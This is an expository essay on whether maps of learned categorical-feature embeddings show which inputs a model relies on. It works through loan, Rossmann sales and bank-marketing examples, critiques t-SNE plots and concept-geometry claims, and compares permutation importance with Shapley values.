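# Learned feature embeddings as explanations of which inputs a model relies on

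## Categorical features, embeddings and the claim about them

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network learns to assign to one value of a non-numerical input, such as the occupation "nurse" or the region "North". Networks that predict sales, loan repayment or illness from tables of records can hold thousands of these lists. Researchers often find that values people would call related have embeddings that are close together, and some papers present maps of these distances as a way to understand the model. Inferring the model's reasoning from such a map takes several steps, and one of them can fail even when the map is accurate.

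### From a table of records to numbers

Tabular data, as Singh and Bedathur (2023), in *Embeddings for Tabular Data*, define it, consists of rows that represent samples and columns that represent their attributes. Take a lender that wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. Each row describes one past applicant:

| Occupation | Region | Income band | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | North | 3 | yes |
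| teacher | North | 3 | yes |
| electrician | South | 4 | yes |
| waiter | Coast | 1 | no |

A categorical feature is an input that takes one of a fixed set of values with no built-in numerical meaning, such as occupation or region. Income bands have an order, but this loan model receives each band only as a label, so income band is also categorical here.

A neural network multiplies and adds, so the labels have to be converted to numbers. Numbering the occupations from 1 to 4 would introduce meaningless arithmetic relationships between them. *Entity Embeddings of Categorical Variables* (Guo and Berkhahn, 2016) gives the example of colours: if 1, 2 and 3 stand for red, blue and yellow, it doesn't follow that blue is the average of red and yellow. One-hot coding avoids this problem by giving each value its own position in a list, with 1 there and 0 everywhere else, so that nurse becomes (1,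 0, 0, 0) and teacher becomes (0, 1, 0, 0).

One-hot codes can be very long, since a feature with a million values needs a million positions. They also carry no information about which values are similar. *Embeddings and Attention in Predictive Modeling* (2021), an actuarial paper, notes that the columns are all orthogonal (at right angles to each other). Every pair of values is the same distance apart (√2, or about 1.41), so nurse is exactly as far from teacher as from waiter.

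### The embedding table

An embedding table replaces the one-hot code with a shorter vector that the network learns. It is a matrix with one row for each value of the feature. Suppose the loan model uses two numbers for each occupation and training has produced these (invented) entries:

| Occupation | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| teacher | 0.8 | 0.6 |
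| electrician | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| waiter | −0.6 | 0.8 |

When a teacher applies, the model looks up the second row and passes (0.8, 0.6) to its later layers. The table for a feature with q values and embeddings of d numbers has size q × d (Simchoni and Rosset, 2025, *MMbeddings*). Real tables are bigger than the one in this example. Guo and Berkhahn's model of sales at the German chain Rossmann uses ten numbers to represent each of 1,115 shops.

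The lookup may seem like a special device, but it is equivalent to an ordinary linear layer (one that only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results) placed on top of the one-hot code. Write x for the one-hot code and W for the table. The layer's output is z = Wᵀx, which for the teacher comes to

0 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0 × (1.6, 1.2) + 0 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, 0.6).

The zeros remove every row except the teacher's from the result. *Sparsity-Preserving Differentially Private Training of Large Embedding Models* (Ghazi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) explains that, in practice, software skips the multiplication and fetches the row directly, because tables can have millions of rows. The equivalence also matters for interpretation, because it means that the entries of an embedding table are weights, which training adjusts in the same way as the network's other weights, and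 that no separate process sorts the occupations by meaning.

Training works by gradient descent. The model makes a prediction, a loss function scores how wrong it was, and calculus supplies the gradient: the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. Every weight then takes a small step the opposite way. Rong (2014), in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*, derives the rule for a network that learns vectors for words, and the same form holds for occupations:

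new row = old row − η × g,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that the model looked up, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Say a teacher's application yields g = (0.5, −0.2) and η is 0.1. The teacher's row moves from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.75, 0.62). The other three rows stay exactly where they were, because their one-hot entries were zero and so their gradients are zero.

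The rows for nurse and teacher never affect each other directly. If they end up close together, it is because training moved each of them separately into the same area. Each update depends on the prediction error, the applicant's other inputs and the weights in later layers. Nurses and teachers who repay at similar rates in similar circumstances will tend to produce similar updates, which is the informal reason to expect related values to move closer together. An occupation that rarely occurs in the records gets few updates and may stay near its random starting point.

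### Measuring closeness

Embedding geometry is the collective name for the distances, angles, lengths and clusters among embeddings. Two measures of closeness dominate. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points. For nurse and teacher it is

√((0.6 − 0.8)² + (0.8 − 0.6)²) = √0.08 ≈ 0.28.

Cosine similarity ignores length and compares directions only. It divides the sum of the products of matching coordinates by the product of the two vectors' lengths, and gives 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Nurse and teacher both have length 1, so theirs is

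(0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) / (1 × 1) = 0.96.

An occupation's nearest neighbour can depend on whether we choose Euclidean distance or cosine similarity as the measure. Teacher's nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance is nurse, at 0.28, while electrician is at 1.00. By cosine similarity it is electrician, with the maximum score of 1, because electrician's vector is teacher's vector doubled.

Distances between embeddings exist whether or not a model has learned anything. *Embeddings and Attention in Predictive Modeling* illustrates the format with randomly generated two-dimensional embeddings for US states, and every state in such a table still has a nearest neighbour.

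### Separate spaces and shared spaces

Many models embed each feature in its own space. Guo and Berkhahn give every feature a separate table, with a vector length chosen for that feature, and concatenate the vectors to form the input of the next layer. If the loan model does this with two numbers for occupation and three for region, the distance between "nurse" and "North" is undefined, since a list of two numbers cannot be subtracted from a list of three. If both features had two numbers, the subtraction would be possible but the result would not be meaningful, because the next layer applies separate weights to each coordinate and nothing in training aligns the first coordinate of occupation with the first coordinate of region.

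Other models place all values in one shared space. Text models, for example, look up all the words of a document in the same table. *XTab* (2023) does the same for tabular data, with a single matrix that holds every category in a dataset. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) trained a model called life2vec on Danish national registers. One table of 280-dimensional vectors holds occupations, municipalities, industries, diagnoses and 100 bands of income, and the paper compares them all by cosine distance. The neighbours of "travel agent" include another occupation, "travel consultant", and an industry, aviation, which could not be compared with an occupation if the two had separate spaces.

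A model can keep a separate embedding table for each column and still let researchers compare values from different columns. *TabTransformer* (Huang, Khetan and colleagues, 2020) does this by giving all the vectors the same width and running them through the same stack of Transformer layers. These layers mix information from the rest of the row into each vector, producing a contextual embedding, so the vector for "teacher" varies with the applicant's other values.

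### What people infer from the map

Claims about these maps vary in strength. *Multiple Yield Curve Modeling and Forecasting using Deep Learning* (2024) states as fact that distances between values in an embedding layer reflect their similarity with respect to the quantity being predicted. Guo and Berkhahn write that the method "reveals the intrinsic properties of the categorical variables". *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), which is about explaining models of tabular data, goes further and calls for future research to find distances, computed from a network's internal states, under which "proximity strictly quantifies functional equivalence". Nobody has yet shown that ordinary embedding distances have this property.

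Huang and colleagues make the claim using data similar to the loan example. They trained TabTransformer on a bank's marketing records, took the contextual embeddings from its last layer and plotted them with t-SNE, a technique that reduces many dimensions to two and is designed to keep neighbouring points close. In the plot, the embedding for having a housing loan was near the one for being in default. The embedding for being a student was near those for being single, having tertiary education and having no housing loan. They count this as "better interpretability".

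In the same experiment, a plainer network without the Transformer layers showed no such pattern, and many unrelated values sat together in its plot. It still scored 92.9 against TabTransformer's 93.4 on a measure of ranking quality where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. This is a reason for caution, because a model can predict almost as well on this dataset without the tidy clusters.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

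A map of this kind is a post hoc explanation, an account of a model's behaviour produced after training by a method outside the model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) contrasts such explanations with transparency, where a person can follow the mechanism itself, and lists t-SNE plots of learned representations among the common post hoc methods. Embeddings are an awkward case because the model does compute with them, but the analyst later chooses the distance measure, projects the embeddings to two dimensions and interprets the clusters. I suspect the map appeals to people partly because it is made from the model's own values, which makes the analyst's interpretation feel like a description of the model.

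An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it describes what actually produces the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that this is dangerous. They imagine a judge who is shown a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

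Better decisions by users who see an explanation don't show that the explanation is faithful, either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. For similar reasons, they want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement and human-made labels.

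That rule applies to embedding maps. Savcisens and colleagues note that life2vec's occupations cluster roughly according to the international standard classification of occupations. This is good evidence that the space matches categories people already use, which makes the map plausible. But a model could reproduce the whole classification in its embedding table and still not use occupation to predict who will die.

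Faithfulness is hard to test directly because researchers cannot simply observe a model's decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they therefore rely on proxies, whose results can differ across tasks and models. *Interpretable vs Learned Encoders for High-Cardinality Fraud Detection* (2026) describes practitioners at banks who must already choose between learned embeddings and simpler codes, while model-risk rules such as SR 11-7 in the United States require them to explain their scores.

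### The inference in five steps

Suppose the lender's analyst finds nurse and teacher side by side on the map and concludes that the loan model relies on occupation, meaning that its output would change if the occupation changed and the other inputs stayed fixed. The analyst adds that the model does so by treating the two professions as one kind of applicant. The conclusion needs all of the following:

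1. **The pattern is real.** Nurse and teacher are closer than chance, the choice of measure or the flattening to two dimensions would make them.
2. **The model's function fixes the pattern.** Another set of weights that gave every applicant the same score would put the two occupations close together as well.
3. **The pattern is more than an imprint of the data.** It does not merely record that nurses and teachers turn up in the same regions and income bands.
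4. **The model uses the information.** What the embeddings encode about occupation makes a difference to the score.
5. **The model uses it as the picture suggests.** The score depends on the likeness between the professions that the analyst saw on the map, and not on some other property of the same vectors.

Evidence for one step does not establish the next. In life2vec, for example, the model received income bands as 100 arbitrary labels and arranged them in perfect order from lowest to highest. Luck cannot explain that order, so the first step holds. But the embedding space formed in a first stage of training, when the model learned to fill in missing events and classify the order of sequences, before it learned to predict deaths. The ordering alone therefore leaves the fourth step open for that prediction. To address that step, Savcisens and colleagues measured how the prediction responds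 to a shift in a direction such as "high income". The five steps need to be tested one by one, starting with whether the pattern exists and whether it would have appeared anyway.

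## Patterns found in embeddings, and whether they would appear anyway

Papers that present embedding maps tend to report that "similar" or "correlated" values lie close together. Those words have at least three meanings here, and a plot can be good evidence for one of them and no evidence for the others.

Two values can have similar effects on the target. If nurses and teachers with the same region and income repay at the same rate, the loan model can treat them alike without losing accuracy. Two values can also occur together. Most students in a bank's records are single, so "student" and "single" often appear in the same rows. Or people may consider two values alike regardless of what the records contain, as most would nurse and midwife.

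Values from the same column do not co-occur directly. An applicant has one occupation, so "nurse" and "teacher" never appear in the same row. At most, they appear with the same regions and income bands.

### Shops and states

Guo and Berkhahn used 1,017,210 daily sales records from Rossmann's 1,115 shops, covering about two and a half years. Their network predicted a day's sales from seven inputs: the shop, its state, whether it was running a promotion, and four parts of the date. After training, they used t-SNE to plot the embeddings of the German states in two dimensions and found that the plot resembled the map of Germany "surprisingly well". Three eastern states, Sachsen, Thüringen and Sachsen-Anhalt, appeared together on the right, and a group of western states appeared on the left. The notes to the published code, *entity embedding rossmann*, show the plot beside the map and stress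 that the algorithm had no information about geography.

Guo and Berkhahn attribute the pattern to neighbouring states having similar economies and cultures. Neighbouring states also often share holidays, and shopping patterns around those dates could produce some of the resemblance. The state labels themselves came from a competitor in the same forecasting contest, who worked out each shop's state by matching its closing days to the states' holiday calendars. The embeddings were trained only to reduce errors in predicted sales, so the plot is at most evidence of similar effects on sales. The state is also a redundant input, since every shop belongs to exactly one state and the network could have learned everything it needed from the shop's number.

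The shop embeddings give firmer evidence. Guo and Berkhahn plotted each shop's sales against its position along the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most, and the sales followed a smooth curve. Other directions, including two picked at random, showed no direct relation to sales. The plotting method could not have produced this pattern by itself, because the first component is calculated from the embeddings without using the sales figures.

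They also fed the learned embeddings to other prediction methods in place of the original codes. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error, where 0.07 means predictions were off by 7% on average. They held out a random tenth of the records for the shuffled test and the latest tenth for the other.

| Method | Shuffled, original codes | Shuffled, embeddings | Latest tenth, original codes | Latest tenth, embeddings |
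|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.315 | 0.099 | 0.290 | 0.116 |
| Random forest | 0.167 | 0.089 | 0.158 | 0.108 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.152 | 0.115 |
| Neural network | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.101 | 0.093 |

The first row is the most informative about distances. The nearest-neighbour method predicts a day's sales from the ten most similar days in the records, so its accuracy depends directly on which days count as similar. With one-hot codes, the distance between two days depends only on how many inputs differ, while with embeddings it also depends on which shops and dates are being compared. The error fell by about two thirds with embeddings, so closeness in them does go with similar sales.

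In the last row, a network with one-hot inputs predicted exactly as well as the embedding network on shuffled data and only slightly worse on the latest tenth, so the separate embedding tables added little accuracy. The one-hot network might still have learned similar structure. Its first layer had 1,000 units, which gave each shop a list of 1,000 weights, but Guo and Berkhahn plotted only the embeddings. They also compared embedding distances with a distance computed from the model's outputs, which is a more direct test than any plot.

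### Bank customers

Huang and colleagues describe the values that cluster in TabTransformer's last layer as "highly correlated" and "semantically similar", but their method better supports a third description, that the values occur together. They ran the bank's test customers through the model, collected a contextual embedding for each customer and column, projected the embeddings into two dimensions with t-SNE, and averaged the resulting points for each value. The markers for "student" and "single" are therefore averages over students and single customers, many of whom are the same people. Contextual embeddings also reflect the rest of each person's row. The two markers could easily end up close together even if being a student and being single had opposite effects on the model's prediction of whether a customer would subscribe to a deposit.

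Huang and colleagues included two useful comparisons. Before they entered the Transformer layers, the same embeddings only began to separate facts about the customer (job, education) from facts about the sales call (month, day). The plainer network's embeddings grouped many unrelated values. So t-SNE doesn't produce sensible clusters from every set of embeddings. But TabTransformer beat the plainer network by only half a point on this dataset, compared with an average of 1.0 points over fifteen datasets, where the differences ranged from a loss of 0.4 to a gain of 4.7.

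Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking the Transferability of Tokens in Deep Models for Tabular Data*, found that embeddings looked random after ordinary training. They built an artificial dataset with six features of four values each, in which some values always appeared together, as if every firefighter were male. They trained a linear model on two-dimensional embeddings so they could plot them directly. Values that always appeared together were no closer to each other than other values were, and values of pure noise features were next to values that determined the answer.

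They then added a term to the loss. It represents each row by the average of its embeddings, T, and penalises the squared distance between T and the average S of all rows with the same label:

extra loss = average over rows of ‖T − S‖².

In the loan example, this pulls every row that ended in repayment towards one point and every default towards another, so occupations that appear mostly in repaid rows move together. On the artificial data, the matching values now clustered and the noise values collected in the centre.

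On the bank-marketing data, the extra term produced orderly t-SNE plots that ordinary training had not. Education ran from tertiary through secondary to primary, and marital status ran from divorced through married to single. Neither order is very surprising, because three points placed on a line at random have the right one in the middle a third of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 100 income bands that life2vec put in order. The jobs are more informative than education or marital status. "Retired", "student" and "unknown" formed one layer, and "management" and "admin." formed another. Few people would call a retired person and a student alike, or think either resembled a missing entry. Zhou and colleagues link the layers to the chance of buying the bank's product, so the pattern reflects similar effects on the target, which they trained the model to show.

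Again, accuracy depended little on the pattern. With a Transformer on top, the extra term raised accuracy from 50.5% to 52.2% on the Jannis dataset and from 98.07% to 98.13% on Htru. Zhou and colleagues explain why this can happen in principle. A model with strong enough later layers can predict accurately from random, untrained embeddings, because those layers can learn what each vector stands for.

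More recently, Koloski, Margeloiu and colleagues (2025) took embeddings from a language model instead. In *LLM Embeddings for Deep Learning on Tabular Data*, they turned each entry into a short sentence giving the column's name and its value, and passed the sentence through a text model called BGE. They report that job titles, months and grade averages form "meaningful clusters" in two-dimensional plots, and they credit this grouping for the better predictions. But BGE's weights stayed fixed, so the embeddings reflect how people write about jobs and months, and could not reflect anything about the bank's customers or their deposits. This kind of similarity is closest to what people mean when they call values alike. All the job sentences also share most of their words, so some clustering by column is expected.

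The paper's results also count against the claim that the clusters explain the accuracy. On the bank data, the text embeddings raised the accuracy of a plain network from 88.4% to 90.1%. The paper also plots clusters for a dataset on blood donors, but the text embeddings made all three models slightly worse on that dataset.

### What flattening to two dimensions does

Most of this evidence consists of plots that reduce 32 or 64 dimensions to two, which inevitably loses some information. The two common methods lose different information.

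Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that has most of the remaining spread, and so on. A two-dimensional plot keeps the first two and drops the rest. This can shrink the distance between two points but can never stretch it. If a and b are two embeddings and P is the projection, then

‖Pa − Pb‖ ≤ ‖a − b‖.

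Values that are far apart in a PCA plot are therefore at least that far apart in the full space, but values that touch may differ in a dropped direction. For example, the points (3, 0, 1) and (3, 0, −1) are 2 apart but coincide once the third coordinate is dropped. This is a bigger problem when the two plotted directions account for a smaller percentage of the total spread, so a PCA plot is hard to interpret without that percentage.

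t-SNE makes no attempt to keep distances. For each pair of points it computes a number p that is large if the two are close neighbours in the full space and nearly zero otherwise. The analyst chooses roughly how many neighbours each point should have, a setting known as the perplexity. The algorithm then places the points on the page, computes a matching number q for each pair from the distances there, and shifts the points around to reduce

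the sum over all pairs of p × log(p / q).

True neighbours placed far apart on the page add a lot to the sum, because their p is large and their q is small, while distant points placed close together add almost nothing, because their p is tiny. Close neighbours therefore mostly stay close, but the sizes and positions of clusters and the gaps between them mean little. A different random starting position can give a different layout, and at low perplexity even random noise can form clumps.

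t-SNE shows neighbours fairly well but overall layout badly, so the Rossmann plot is better evidence that the three eastern states sit together than that the whole arrangement resembles the map. The data has only twelve states, so the perplexity can't exceed eleven, and at that value every state counts equally as a neighbour of every other. Viewers can also rotate or mirror the plot to look for a match. A safer test would skip the plot and compare distances in the original embedding with distances in kilometres, then shuffle the states' names many times to see how often a match at least as close arises by chance.

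TabTransformer's plot is also harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues averaged the points after reducing them to two dimensions. If the points for "married" are scattered across the plot, their average falls near the middle, where there may be no actual points. Job, education and marital status did end up near the centre. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model groups facts about customers, but scatter could partly explain their position.

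### Word properties, real and random

Instead of using plots, researchers can train a probe, a small separate model that predicts a property from another model's internal vectors. For example, a probe might predict from the embedding of "raven" that a raven is a bird. In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) tested whether correct predictions like this show that the embedding contains the fact. They used the word embeddings of BERT, a language model whose input layer is a table with 768 numbers for each token.

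They used lists of properties that people had produced for a set of words. One collection, the McRae norms, covers 541 nouns and 2,526 properties, and another, the Buchanan norms, covers 4,436 words. For each word outside its training data, the probe named the ten likeliest properties. The score, F1, combines the share of those ten that are correct with the share of the word's true properties that the ten include, and 1 is perfect. Herasimchyk and colleagues then replaced the inputs and the properties with various controls:

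| What the probe predicts, and from what | McRae | Buchanan |
|---|---|---|
| Real properties, from BERT | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Real properties, from those same properties | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Properties with scrambled categories, from BERT | 0.23 | (not applicable) |
| Random properties, same number per word, from BERT | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Random properties, from those same properties | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| A random number for every property, from BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 |

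The second row gives a ceiling of only 0.27, the score of a probe that received the answers as its input. The ceiling is low largely because 67% of the McRae properties belong to a single word, so a probe cannot learn them from other words. A score of 0.25 looks excellent next to the 0.01 in the last row, which is the usual comparison, but much less so next to the 0.10 that a probe scored on random properties that keep the original number per word.

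In the scrambled-category test, Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each word's true categories with random ones, so that a raven might become a fruit, a musical instrument and a building. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They find this surprising, but I think it's weaker evidence than the rest, because the scrambling left all of a word's other properties intact. A raven has three categories in these norms, while the average word has about thirteen properties.

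A third collection, the Binder norms, has people's ratings of 534 words on 62 scales such as "taste" and "bright". The probe's predictions reached a rank correlation of 0.74 with these ratings. Herasimchyk and colleagues then replaced each rating with the difference in number of letters between the word and the name of the scale, so that "sun" scored 3 on "bright". The probe still reached 0.71. They suspect that the large number of ties explains this high score. Another reason is probably that a short word differs most from the scales with the longest names, whatever the word means, so a probe can do well by ranking the scales in nearly the same order for every word.

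One measure did distinguish real properties from meaningless ones. Herasimchyk and colleagues took the probe's predicted properties for a word, found the ten words with the most similar properties, and counted how many were among the word's ten true neighbours. The share was 0.56 for the Binder ratings, 0.30 for meaningless properties based on word length, and 0.19 for random values. For the McRae norms, it was 0.37 with real properties and 0.19 with random ones. If the neighbours come from the tenth of the words held out for testing, guessing would give about 0.19 (10 out of roughly 53), so the scores for real properties are well above chance.

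They conclude that embeddings and human judgements share a structure of similarities, and that a probe can recover this structure without showing which properties account for it. Two words can be close because both name animals, because both name black things or because they appear in the same sentences, and the distance between them does not distinguish these reasons. An embedding map may well establish that nurse and teacher are neighbours, but the distance cannot show that they are neighbours because both are secure public-sector jobs.

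### Random concepts with the same geometry

Researchers have also claimed to find more elaborate shapes in language models. *Stories in Space*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, cites work from 2026 to support the claim that these models organise emotions in a way that mirrors a psychological model that places them by how pleasant and how intense they are. A dispute over a similar claim shows how much can depend on the choice of controls.

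Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the table at the output end of Google's Gemma-2B, which has a vector of 2,048 numbers for each of about 256,000 tokens. They estimated a vector for a concept such as "animal" from the tokens that name animals. They reported that the vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the corners of a polytope, a flat-sided solid. They also reported that levels of a hierarchy are orthogonal, so that the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal". Before measuring angles, they applied a whitening transformation, which rescales the space so that the token vectors spread equally in every direction.

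Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on concepts that should not have shown these patterns. They made up five nonsense categories, each a list of around a hundred unrelated words, and found the same right angles and solids. The directions for joy and sadness were also at right angles, though they had expected them to be opposite. The patterns appeared even when they replaced Gemma's trained table with random numbers. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the findings are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

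The mathematics behind this is short. If two vectors point in random directions in n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For Gemma's 2,048 dimensions that is about 0.022, so nearly every pair is almost at right angles. Whitening pushes the tokens further in this direction. Golechha and colleagues illustrate the result with six tokens in six dimensions, which whitening can make exactly orthogonal, and a made-up category, "blegg", that contains tokens a, b and c. Suppose each token's vector has length 1 and the category's vector is the average, m = (a + b + c)/3. Then

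m · (a − m) = m · a − m · m = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

Even with the meaningless word "blegg", the category is at right angles to the step from the category to its member, just as "animal" was to the step to "mammal". The solids are equally easy to get, because in so many dimensions a random vector almost never falls inside the solid formed by a handful of others. Almost any set of concepts will therefore form the separate corners of a solid.

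One of the original authors replied under *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, and agreed that the first experiments had lacked sufficient baselines. The author also disputed the plot of emotions, because the critics had not estimated a vector for joy. With that vector included, the cosine between sadness and the step from joy to sadness was 0.68, far from the 0 of a right angle.

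Park and colleagues later added controls to their paper. When they paired each concept with a random parent instead of its true one, the right angles disappeared, so high dimensions alone don't produce them. When they shuffled the vectors among the tokens, the right angles remained. This supported the critics, since shuffling turns every concept into a nonsense category. The right angles remained because every mammal word is also an animal word, so the two estimates share data, as m and a do in the example above. Park and colleagues removed the overlap by estimating each concept from its own random 70% of the words. The real concepts stayed at right angles, while the shuffled ones moved to a cosine of about −0.2, roughly nine standard deviations below what random directions would give.

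I think that result supports the orthogonality finding, but only in the revised experiment. The original plots would have looked much the same for nonsense. Shuffling the table also removed the similarity between sibling concepts such as mammal and bird. The evidence for the solids is weaker. A reader who repeated the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also got solids, although the random sets lay closer to the centre than the animals did. The shape of a solid therefore does not distinguish real categories, though its size might.

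## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

A model relies on a feature if changing the feature's value, while keeping the other inputs fixed, changes the model's output. To test whether the loan model relies on occupation, an analyst can replace "teacher" with "waiter" in a teacher's application, run the model again and compare the two scores. An embedding map shows the vectors that enter the later layers but not what those layers do with them, so it can't replace this test.

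One application isn't enough to describe the whole model, since occupation might matter only for applicants in low income bands. Researchers therefore average over many rows, and the common measures differ in what they average.

### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error when an analyst shuffles one column. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, but it works for any model. For the loan model, the analyst gives each applicant the occupation of a randomly chosen applicant, leaves the other columns in place, and computes

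importance = average of L(y, f(shuffled row)) − average of L(y, f(original row)),

where f is the trained model, y is the true outcome and L is the loss. If the average loss is 0.10 on the original rows and 0.15 on the shuffled ones, the importance of occupation is 0.05. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the two averages instead and call the ratio "model reliance". Here it is 1.5, and a ratio of 1 would mean that shuffling made no difference to the loss.

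Both versions measure damage to accuracy, but a model's output can change without any such damage. Suppose the loan model adds points for odd application numbers, which have nothing to do with repayment. Shuffling the numbers changes many scores, but on new applicants the average loss stays about the same, because the points were random to begin with. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, discuss an index that leaves the outcomes out:

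index = ½ × average of (f(shuffled row) − f(original row))².

This index is zero only if the model doesn't depend on the feature, so it fits the definition of reliance better than permutation importance does.

### Shapley values

A Shapley value describes a single prediction. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 to divide a group's payoff among its members. In machine learning, the features take the place of the members, and the payoff is the gap between one applicant's score and the average score.

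The calculation reveals the applicant's features one at a time. Write S for the set of features revealed so far and v(S) for the expected score at that point. The Shapley value of feature j is

φ(j) = average over all possible orders of [v(S with j added) − v(S)].

The formula doesn't specify what to do about the features that are still hidden. There are two common choices:

- **Interventional:** v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest), where x_S holds the applicant's revealed values and X_rest comes from randomly chosen rows.
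- **Conditional:** v(S) = average of f(X) over the rows that match the applicant on S.

Suppose only the occupation on a nurse's application is revealed. To compute the interventional form, the analyst changes the occupation in every record to "nurse", leaves region and income band unchanged, and averages the model's scores. To compute the conditional form, the analyst averages the model's scores for the actual nurses. If nurses earn more than most applicants, their average score can be high even if the model ignores occupation.

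The interventional form measures how much entering a value into the model changes the score, while the conditional form measures how much learning the value should change someone's guess about the score. According to Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two agree only when the features are independent of each other.

A model can rely on a feature even when the feature's interventional value is zero. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) explain in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that for a linear model the value is β × (x − μ), where β is the feature's weight and μ its average. An applicant with exactly average income therefore gets a value of zero for income, however large the weight is, so a claim about the whole model needs values from many applicants.

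### Two identical columns

Suppose a dataset has two input columns, x1 and x2, and an outcome y. In half the rows all three are 1, and in the other half all three are 0. The models f = x1, f = x2 and f = (x1 + x2)/2 all fit this data perfectly. No test on the recorded rows can distinguish them, because they give the same output on every row.

The three models rely on x1 and x2 differently. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 with x2 fixed raises the output by 1 in the first model, 0 in the second and 0.5 in the third. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work out both kinds of Shapley value for f = x1, and the same steps give the values for the other two models. Each cell in the table gives the result for x1 followed by the result for x2. The Shapley values are for a data row in which x1 and x2 are both 1, and permutation importance uses squared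 error.

| Model | Reliance | Permutation importance | Interventional Shapley | Conditional Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

For f = x1, the conditional form gives x2 a value of ¼, even though the model never reads x2. With nothing revealed, the expected output is ½. Revealing x2 = 1 first raises it to 1, since every row with x2 = 1 also has x1 = 1. Revealing x2 after x1 adds nothing. The average over the two orders is ½ × (1 − ½) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ¼. In the interventional form, x1 is still drawn from a random row after x2 is revealed, so the expected output stays at ½ and x2 gets zero.

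The last column is identical for all three models because the conditional form uses only outputs on rows that exist. This form therefore can't measure reliance when columns are duplicates. Permutation importance does distinguish the models, but it can understate reliance. The averaging model has a low score for each column, though shuffling both together would raise its error by the full 0.5.

More extreme models, such as f = 3x1 − 2x2, fit equally well. Raising x2 by 1 while holding x1 fixed lowers this model's output by 2, even though x2 and the outcome are perfectly correlated in the data. Correlation in the data therefore can't show which inputs a model relies on, or even whether raising an input raises or lowers the output.

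Columns in real data are rarely exact copies, but strong correlation causes much the same problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a credit model whose inputs include annual income and debt-to-income ratio. Across 20 retrainings that differ only in the random seed, income can rank as the most important input about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. The paper also reports a survey of 77 public datasets, which found unstable rankings of this kind in 68%.

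They also prove that no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retrainings and complete (without ties) when features are collinear. The argument is that if one trained model relies more on income and another relies more on the debt ratio, any fixed ranking that puts one feature above the other is wrong about one of the models. They propose averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but a lender uses one particular model, which may rely almost entirely on income.

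Fisher and colleagues instead report a range, from the least to the most that any nearly optimal model relies on a feature. They applied this approach to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Since they couldn't inspect COMPAS, they looked at models that predict its scores well, and concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one model in their set relies on these features to the same degree as COMPAS.

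Changing how a model measures distance can have a similar effect. Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation*, classified brain scans using two measures of distance between the same data matrices. On structural MRI scans, the two classifiers scored 0.825 and 0.826, where 0.5 is chance, but they ranked the influential brain regions differently. This is looser than the duplicate-column case, because classifiers with similar overall accuracy may still have disagreed about individual patients.

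### The shop and the state

The Rossmann sales model has the same problem, because the shop's number already determines the state. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model predicted the logarithm of sales as A(state) + B(shop), plus terms for the date and promotions. Adding 0.1 to A for Bayern and subtracting 0.1 from B for every shop in Bayern would leave every prediction on the records unchanged. The regional part of sales can therefore be split between the state and shop terms in any proportion. The real network is more complicated, but it has the same ambiguity, since any function of shop and state matches some function of the shop alone on every record.

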